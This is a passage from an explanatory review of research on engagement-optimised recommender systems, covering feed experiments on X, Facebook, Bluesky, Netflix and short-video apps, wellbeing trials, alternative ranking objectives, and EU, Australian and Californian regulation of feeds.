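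The timing of the studies also matters. Meta was suppressing election misinformation for part of its study. Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs several months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and they stress that the results depend on the owner's preferences. But earlier research had found that the ranking already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. Nobody has yet published a test of switching the ranking on at Facebook, which would show whether the asymmetry is specific to X.

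### What a chronological comparison mixes together

These studies measure the effect of a whole ranking system, and predicted engagement is only one part of it, so they don't isolate the effect of optimising engagement. X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the chronological feed leaves out. Platforms also add hand-written rules, as X's published code shows, and may demote spam or promote particular people. Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint lists the accounts that Twitter's ranking amplified most, and Musk's was far ahead of every other.

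These parts can work against each other. Suppose that 10% of the posts in a chronological feed are hostile. Scoring posts by predicted engagement raises the share to 16%, and a filter for abusive accounts then lowers it to 9%. A comparison of the two feeds would show that ranking lowers the share by one percentage point, although the engagement score raised it by six. Something like this may have happened on Facebook, where the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The ranking also included the emergency changes and other filters, so the result doesn't show that pursuing engagement reduces misinformation.

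A chronological feed is also biased, because it favours whoever posts most often. This is presumably one reason why posts from news organisations made up more than a quarter of the chronological feed on X. A chronological feed also makes people spend less time on the platform, so any effect on attitudes could come from seeing fewer posts rather than different ones.

A cleaner test would change only the weight on predicted engagement and keep the candidate posts and filters the same. The closest published attempt is an experiment by William Brady and colleagues, who built their own feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 2,000 users to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a feed designed to limit the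 influence of extreme users, for eight weeks around the 2024 US election.

The engagement-ranked feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Since the researchers wrote the ranking themselves, an owner's preferences or an undisclosed filter can't explain the increase. People with the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. These results support the Twitter audits' findings on content and add evidence that engagement ranking distorts people's impressions of one another. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the engagement-ranked and chronological feeds still differed in how recent their posts were.

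The effects on individuals may also understate the effects on a whole society. In all these experiments, most other users kept their usual feeds, and authors went on writing for the audience the usual ranking gave them. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage for everyone, authors might write less of it, which would change even chronological feeds. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't detect this.

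The studies provide still less evidence about reinforcement learning, because none of the experiments compared a short-sighted recommender with one that plans ahead for the same reward. Twitter's 2023 ranking predicted ten kinds of response to a single tweet and, like X's current formula, did not plan ahead. Brady and colleagues also ranked posts by predicted engagement.

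## What does engagement optimisation do to time spent, choice and wellbeing?

In Meta's 2020 experiments, people who lost the ranked feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. The rest of each app stayed the same, so the change in ranking caused the drop. Most experiments on wellbeing restrict a whole app, including its messages, notifications and endless scrolling, so they can't show how much the recommender contributes. Correlations between heavy use and low mood are even weaker evidence, because people who feel low may use their phones more.

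### Replacing the recommender with chance

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) isolated the effect of the recommender on an Indian short-video platform with about 200 million users. The experiment gave 2 million users randomly chosen posts and compared them with 6 million who kept the usual feed, which the platform optimises for time spent. Over a month, the random feed reduced time on the platform by 35% but posts viewed by only 14%, from 247 to 212, so people spent about a quarter less time on each post.

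The random feed also reduced views of toxic posts by 27%. The toxic posts in this study were mostly attacks on India's Muslim minority. People who had previously seen the largest number of toxic posts saw 49% fewer than similar people with the usual feed, but those who had seen the fewest saw 13 a month instead of 10. The first group also reduced their use of the platform the most, and reported spending more time on other platforms.

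The 35% shows how much use depends on personalisation in an app that offers little besides its feed, but not how much of that use people regret. A random feed finds fewer videos that people can't stop watching, but also fewer that they are glad to have seen.

### What Netflix's recommender adds

Netflix users can also search for a title or continue one they have started, so one would expect the recommender to matter less there. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated the recommender's contribution with a statistical model of what 2 million American subscribers watched over 35 days in early 2025. The model infers each person's tastes from their viewing history and treats a title as more likely to be watched when the homepage recommends it. The researchers then used the model to calculate what people would have watched with simpler recommenders.

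| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the type Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. Switching from recommending the same popular titles to everyone to using the current system would raise it by about 14% (1/0.88). Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles. With four titles, it is 0.25 if each has a quarter of viewing and 0.52 if one has 70% and the others have 10% each.

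No subscriber received these simpler recommenders. To check the model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran a five-week experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of where viewing would move correlated with the results at 0.86. This supports the model for modest changes to the homepage, but replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change.

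*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept one group on a frozen version of its recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2%, and reduced the concentration of viewing by 1.2%. Viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly to the rest of the more popular half of the catalogue. The less popular half gained almost nothing.

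Aridor and colleagues explain this with a recommender that suggests hits when it can't confidently predict what someone wants. As it improves, it can predict who would like a moderately popular title, but obscure titles still have too few viewers to learn from. Better recommenders therefore don't have to concentrate viewing on hits, although the table suggests that cruder ones do concentrate it.

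Viewers showed some signs of benefiting. The number of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes (or in full) rose by 1.3%, and the number of positive ratings they gave rose by 0.57%. However, the share of titles that earned a positive rating fell slightly, perhaps because people cared less about the extra titles. Both studies measure engagement and consumption, not welfare, and Zielnicki and colleagues explicitly avoid precise claims about the recommender's value to users. Netflix employed or paid everyone who wrote the two papers.

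### A campaign against late-night viewing

A recommender also learns from what people do when a platform tries to change their habits. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign in which a large Chinese short-video app tried to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip.

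The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the group with the boost used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. At the average use of 1.8 hours a day, the overall increase is a little over two minutes a day. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

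Only 18% of the group received a clip, compared with 2% of other users. If the campaign worked only through the clips, late-night use rose by about 93% among people who saw one because of the boost.

The paper attributes the lasting increase to what the recommender learned from responses to the clips, because the app had previously shown some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. Over the next eight weeks, the share of videos about games in their feeds rose by 3.9% and the share about anime by 2.5%. The categories that gained tended to be ones that celebrity fans already watched. The boost did not apply to live streams, and viewing of them stayed the same.

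But the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%, from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04%. Such a small shift can hardly explain why late-night use stayed several per cent higher for two months. The researchers suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category, since people watched more of what it showed them. This is plausible, but no group saw the clips while the recommender ignored their responses, so the experiment shows that the campaign increased use, while the recommender's role is inferred. The researchers also did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so it is unknown whether the extra viewing did any harm.

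### How much use would people rather avoid?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether people use social media more than they want to. As mentioned earlier, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own use. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use in 2020. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

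The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the next three weeks. Using the apps less therefore seems to weaken the habit.

In a separate random draw, some participants got a tool for setting daily limits that, in most cases, they could not override immediately. They were not paid to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that some of them had trouble limiting their use without it.

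Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This is more than twice the reduction from the limits, because in their model using the apps less today also reduces the desire to use them later. Unlike the measured 16% reduction from the limits, the 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions about habits.

The excess also varied widely between participants. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

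People can overuse social media and still benefit greatly from it overall. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, beyond anything users pay.

These results support one assumption of the two-selves model, that people's use can exceed what they would choose on reflection. They don't show that recommenders cause the excess, because the experiment changed payments and limits but not the feeds. The total also includes web browsing, much of which involves no feed. A direct test would give people different recommenders and measure whether their demand for limits changed. The data also predate much of the growth in short-video feeds, which may have made the problem worse.

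### Hiding toxic posts

Another way to study unwanted engagement is to remove content that people may react to without valuing it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments that software rated as toxic, about 7% of the total, from a random group of participants.

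Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day. Time on YouTube, where the extension hid comments but not videos, fell by 6.8%, or 0.6 minutes. Time on Twitter did not change significantly. Participants spent 1.8 minutes a day more on 38 other websites, which nearly offsets the 1.9 minutes lost by Facebook and YouTube. A platform that removes toxic posts may therefore lose users' time and advertising to rivals without reducing people's total screen time.

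The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out whether they valued such posts. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Some evidence suggested that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones, but this was not true of posts that merely contained swearing. More engagement can therefore accompany less benefit, but some posts that the software classifies as toxic entertain people.

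The extension hid posts only after the platforms had ranked them, so this experiment measures the effect of the content rather than of the recommender. Kalra's results help connect the two, because the engagement-ranked feed in India showed people more toxic posts on average than a random feed did.

### Does using less make people feel better?

Randomised trials with adults generally find that it does, by a small amount. The table gives effects in standard deviations, where positive numbers are improvements.

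| What people gave up | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 39% of their use, for payment | Overall wellbeing | +0.09 |
| About 17% of their use, through limits | Overall wellbeing | +0.04, not significant |
| Facebook for six weeks | Happiness, depression and anxiety combined | +0.060 |
| Instagram for six weeks | Happiness, depression and anxiety combined | +0.041 |
| Some or all social media, ten trials combined | Depressive symptoms | +0.25 |

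The first two rows come from the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) describes the two large trials behind the Facebook and Instagram figures, which took place before the 2020 US election. In each trial, one group left the platform for six weeks and a comparison group left for only the first week. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who gave up Facebook for the whole period felt better than about 52% of the comparison group. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the score by 0.111, according to Business Today (2026).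 The researchers call these age and gender comparisons exploratory, so they need confirmation. Business Today also reports that people moved their time to other apps rather than cutting their screen time. The trials therefore measure the effect of swapping one app for others, many of which also have recommenders.

The largest figure comes from *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), which combined ten trials with a total of 1,491 participants. Its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.41, after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect of 0.25 would put the average person who cut back ahead of 60% of those who did not. But the trials were small, with about 150 people each, and their results varied considerably. Participants also know whether they have given up social media, and those who expect to feel better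 may report that they do. The election trials have this weakness too, but they are larger, so their results are less likely to be due to chance.

None of the trials in the table isolates the recommender's effect. The closest test is the 2023 experiment on X, in which switching from a chronological to a ranked feed had no significant effect on wellbeing over seven weeks. Researchers can now run more such tests without a platform's cooperation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built a browser extension that reorders, removes or adds posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, and 9,386 people kept it installed for at least a week.

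Trials that take individuals off an app can also miss effects on other people. Someone who quits Instagram on their own may lose touch with friends who stay, which wouldn't happen if they all quit together. In their policy paper, Allcott and colleagues cite research in which social media benefited users considered in isolation, but its overall effect was negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users.

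### Adolescents

Friends' use matters especially at school, but there is little randomised evidence on adolescents. Allcott and colleagues studied only adults, and point out that young people may form habits more easily but may also gain more from online social contact. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence*, a preregistered British study, tested whether 13- to 18-year-olds would accept 21 days without smartphones or social media. If its 82 participants were split equally into two groups, the margin of error would be about 0.43 standard deviations, several times the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram in the election trials.

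The British government has also tested restrictions with 13- to 17-year-olds in 309 households. For a month, families tried a daily limit of 15 minutes per app, an overnight curfew or the removal of selected apps. ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that participants in all three groups described better sleep, better concentration and more time with their families. These self-reports may partly reflect what families hoped would happen.

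A much larger trial in Bradford should give better evidence. St John's College, Cambridge's *UK teens to have social media curfew in world-first mental health study* describes a plan to recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from ten schools. For half the year groups, an app will cap daily social media use and block it at night. Because whole year groups are assigned together, many of a pupil's friends will face the same limits. The restrictions will last six weeks, and Bradford Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial* gave autumn 2026 as the starting date. The researchers will measure anxiety, sleep and bullying, among other outcomes. The app restricts social media as a whole, so even a clear improvement would not show how much of the harm came from recommenders.

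## Which other objectives have been tried, and what does the law require?

A cap on screen time leaves the recommender's objective unchanged, but operators can also change the objective. Doing so could change the order of the two posts scored earlier with X's weights. The photo of a campsite scored 0.05 and the attack on people who light campfires scored 0.11, so ranking by predicted engagement puts the attack first.

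### Survey answers and quality ratings

The simplest change adds a term to the score:

score = predicted engagement + λ × predicted answer,

where the answer might be the chance that the user, if asked, would call the post worth their time. Suppose this chance is 40% for the photo and 10% for the attack. The photo ranks first once λ exceeds 0.2, because 0.05 + 0.4λ is then greater than 0.11 + 0.1λ. With a smaller λ, the platform collects the answers but ranks these two posts exactly as before.

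Most users never answer a survey, so a model has to predict what they would say. The recommender can exploit this model's errors, as it can with any learned reward. If the model predicts satisfaction mainly from watch time, adding its predictions to the reward does little more than give watch time extra weight.

Expert ratings of quality can replace survey answers. Stray and colleagues tested a related rule in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition for alternative ranking algorithms. Judges chose three entries, and the organisers added two algorithms. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension either applied one of the five algorithms to each participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or left the feeds unchanged.

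One of the five, Add News, inserted posts from 95 news organisations that experts rated as credible, matched to the user's interests, making up to 15% of the feed news. It reduced affective polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. But participants' knowledge of the news did not measurably improve, and they reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations. Such a rule can also be abused if it rates outlets rather than individual articles, because a credible outlet's clickbait gets the same boost as its best reporting.

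### Limiting harm

A platform can keep maximising engagement but set a limit on harm. The usual way to enforce the limit is to give harm a price, μ:

score = predicted engagement − μ × predicted harm.

The system raises μ while average harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm falls below. If a classifier gives the attack a harm score of 0.6 and the photo 0.02, the photo ranks first once μ exceeds about 0.10. The penalty on preference shifts described earlier has the same form, with the change in a user's tastes counted as the harm.

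Platforms' own tests suggest that this can be done with little loss of engagement. Kuaishou's penalty on content farms didn't lower watch time, and YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos hadn't lowered it after three months. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review showing that TikTok had also run a test, in which a control group of about 10% of its users didn't receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. A single death can't show whether the changes work, but comparing a control group that large with other users could, and it could also show how much the changes reduce engagement.

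### Moving hostile posts up and down

The experiment on X mentioned earlier, in which researchers moved hostile posts within the ranked feed, tested a strict version of this rule. The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server, which returned it in a new order. This added about three seconds to the feed's first load in every group, including the control groups.

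The server picked out the political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight features: hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of other people, a wish to keep one's distance from opponents, and a biased reading of politicised facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. They made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the feeds changed.

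The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024 and ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, while the other added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each lasted ten days and left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in short surveys in the feed and in a questionnaire the day after the experiment.

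| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger in the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
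| Sadness in the feed, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Share of posts reposted | 0.46% against 0.74%, not significant | 1.07% against 0.52%, not significant |

The intervals for the day after come close to zero, but the two experiments support each other because feelings moved in opposite directions, as predicted. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect of the extension. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. Because the extension changed only the order and mix of posts, the result is better evidence about content than a comparison with a chronological feed, which changes many things at once.

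This experiment is weak evidence about lasting change, because participants had the altered feed for seven days and the effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable the day after. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between the parties, but a small change measured after a week may fade, unlike a long national trend. They also recruited only people with some politics in their feeds, during an election campaign.

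Piccardi and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that any effect on engagement would be small. Reposting was 38% lower with fewer hostile posts and about twice as high with more of them. Neither difference was statistically significant in samples this size, but a platform would care a great deal about a true drop of 38%.

If X adopted such a rule, authors would adapt to it. A post with three of the eight features is not demoted at all, so an author could tone down one feature and keep the rest.

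### Approval across opposed groups

Bridging rewards posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. One way to do this is to rank each post by its approval in whichever group likes it least. Suppose 75% of people who dislike campfires approve of the attack, but only 5% of people who light them do. For the photo, the figures are 40% and 30%. If the groups are the same size, the attack has the higher average approval (40% against 35%) but a far lower minimum (5% against 30%), so this rule ranks the photo first.

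The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a version called Diverse Approval. A language model judged whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging, and posts that passed replaced other political and social posts. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarisation, but it was not statistically significant. Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X, while the other four algorithms tested appeared to increase it.

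Two other algorithms ranked posts by bridging style instead. The first used the average of each post's scores for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second also subtracted the average score for insults, attacks on identity, moral outrage and similar features. A thoughtful but furious post that averaged 0.5 for the good qualities and 0.4 for the bad ones would score 0.1 under the second algorithm, below a bland post that averaged 0.3 and 0. Only the second algorithm significantly reduced polarisation (by 0.042 standard deviations), though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

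Across all five algorithms, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own side. The algorithms had no detectable effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten main outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result significant at the 5% level 40% of the time. However, all five estimates pointed the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effects might be larger if a whole platform changed its ranking, because the extension didn't reach phones, where most use takes place, and people posting had no reason to write differently.

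Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.2. The paper's title refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which fits the result for X better than the one for Facebook. If participants used Facebook about as much as those in the earlier experiment on hiding toxic posts, some 14 minutes a day, the fall was about 2.6%, which is large by the standards of Kuaishou's tests. The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not maximising time spent, so a change that reduces hostility need not always reduce the time users spend on a platform.

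The third feed in the Bluesky experiment described earlier instead limited the influence of extreme users. Northwestern University reported that this feed reduced exposure to toxic content and that people enjoyed it just as much.

Users can manipulate bridging by posing as members of the other side when approval comes from real votes, or by tailoring posts to the model when a language model predicts approval. Bridging can also rank a minority's justified complaint as low as an insult, because the people it criticises may give it little approval.

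### Letting users say what they want

A platform can also let users set part of the objective. The visitor might ask for more campsite photos and fewer arguments, and the system would then score the photos higher and the arguments lower, regardless of what the visitor clicks on. The "not interested" button is a crude version of this control, and X gives it a large negative weight.

The best-studied example is a simulated feed of tweets that people said they wanted. It contained less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side. Nobody used the feed, so it is unknown how much engagement would fall. People who post could mislabel their content to match popular requests, and a platform could offer a setting for stating preferences but hide it or let its effect wear off. Following stated wishes can also be unsafe, for example when someone with an eating disorder sincerely asks for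 more videos about losing weight.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act doesn't prescribe an objective for recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them. Article 38 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests). A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to comply.

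Article 34 also requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their systems diligently, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Article 28 requires platforms, including smaller ones, to keep minors safe. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest adapting recommenders to show minors less harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

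The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, challenged the design of TikTok's and Meta's feeds in three preliminary findings in 2026. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Separate findings that year concerned the protection of minors on TikTok and Meta's failure to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. The table shows the three findings on feeds.

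| Date | Service | What the Commission objects to | Company's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender | "Categorically false and entirely meritless" | Preliminary |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalised recommendations | The findings ignore steps Meta has taken to protect teenagers | Preliminary |
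| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the "For You" feed | "Fundamentally inaccurate" | Preliminary |

The February finding comes from the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), and TikTok gave its reply to Gizmodo. In July, according to ABC News' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive* (2026), the Commission told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, encourage breaks more effectively and make its recommender less "engagement-oriented". Meta answered that parents can now block Instagram at night and cap its use at 15 minutes a day, but this reply does not address the recommender's objective. The Commission had already objected that such controls are easy to dismiss and require too much time and skill from parents.

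The November finding deals most directly with the recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed offers more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. In its press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that the system treats repeated watching and liking of such videos as "positive signs of interest". This familiar problem with engagement signals is now part of a legal charge. TikTok has rejected the finding, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

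Martin reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained TikTok's internal documents. They concluded that TikTok's measures for varying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" option stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of how long they watch.

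The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results. On their own, such tests can show that a feed repeats a subject, but not whether the repetition harms viewers, and no published trial has isolated that effect. The legal case requires less proof, because the duty is to assess and reduce risks, and officials say that TikTok had identified some of these risks itself.

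The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would restrict the objective directly by forbidding platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. It is still a proposal, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. With a λ of 0.01, the survey formula above does not rely solely on engagement, but it scores the photo 0.054 and the attack 0.111, so the attack still ranks first. If a rule names the permitted signals but sets no minimum weight, platforms could easily comply without changing the feed.

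### Australia and the United States

The Australian government wants to let people refuse personalised feeds, and on 8 September 2026 it published a draft Digital Duty of Care law for consultation. In *My Feed, My Way* (2026), the Prime Minister of Australia promises that platforms will have to notify all new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, with or without personalised recommendations. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that fines could reach A$109 million and that most experts would have preferred to make the unpersonalised feed the default. The draft is vaguer than the announcement. According to Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), who support the duty of care but not the off switch, in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, it requires "user empowerment tools" but does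 not yet specify them.

California has gone further for children with a 2024 law, SB 976, which forbids services from showing an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors unless a parent consents. An addictive feed is broadly one that selects posts using information about the user. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, challenged the law for violating free speech. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit declined to block the rule on feeds but blocked a related rule on displaying the number of likes. The court did not decide whether personalised feeds are protected speech, which it thought would depend on how each feed works. TikTok has reached a settlement in Alabama, but European officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

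### What an opt-out would change

The effect of an opt-out is proportional to how many users take it. Replacing the recommender with random posts reduced views of toxic posts by 27% in the Indian experiment. If 5% of users switched to such a feed, and they were typical users, total views of toxic posts would fall by about 1.4%. If that feed were the default and half of users kept it, the fall would be about 13.5%. The default may therefore matter more than the right to opt out. Take-up need not be tiny, since 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using the chronological feed, but they were active users in a paid study.

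Even if many people opted out, the results might not be what supporters hope for. In the earlier experiments, switching off the ranking had no detectable effect on political attitudes. On Facebook, it reduced use but increased the amount of untrustworthy content. An opt-out still lets people who dislike the recommender avoid it, which is a reasonable aim in itself.

### What a rule on design can reach

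The TikTok case also shows why regulators have moved from regulating content to regulating design. Officials told Martin that they deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as those in which people describe what they eat in a day. Each video may be harmless alone, and the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds in a row. A content rule has to allow or forbid each video, so it would either permit the whole sequence or ban material that most viewers can watch safely. A design rule can limit how much of one person's feed such videos take up. In a decision process, a content rule removes an action for everyone, while a design rule constrains the policy, which can consider what the user has already seen.

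Such a limit still needs a numerical threshold and a classifier to recognise the videos, and the classifier will make errors. The Commission has told Meta to make its recommender less engagement-oriented but has not said publicly how much less or how to measure it. A platform could lower the weight on watch time and raise the weight on a signal that closely tracks it, and the feed would hardly change. Regulators can guard against this by testing the feeds that users receive, as the Commission says it did with TikTok, instead of relying on the platform's description of its formula.
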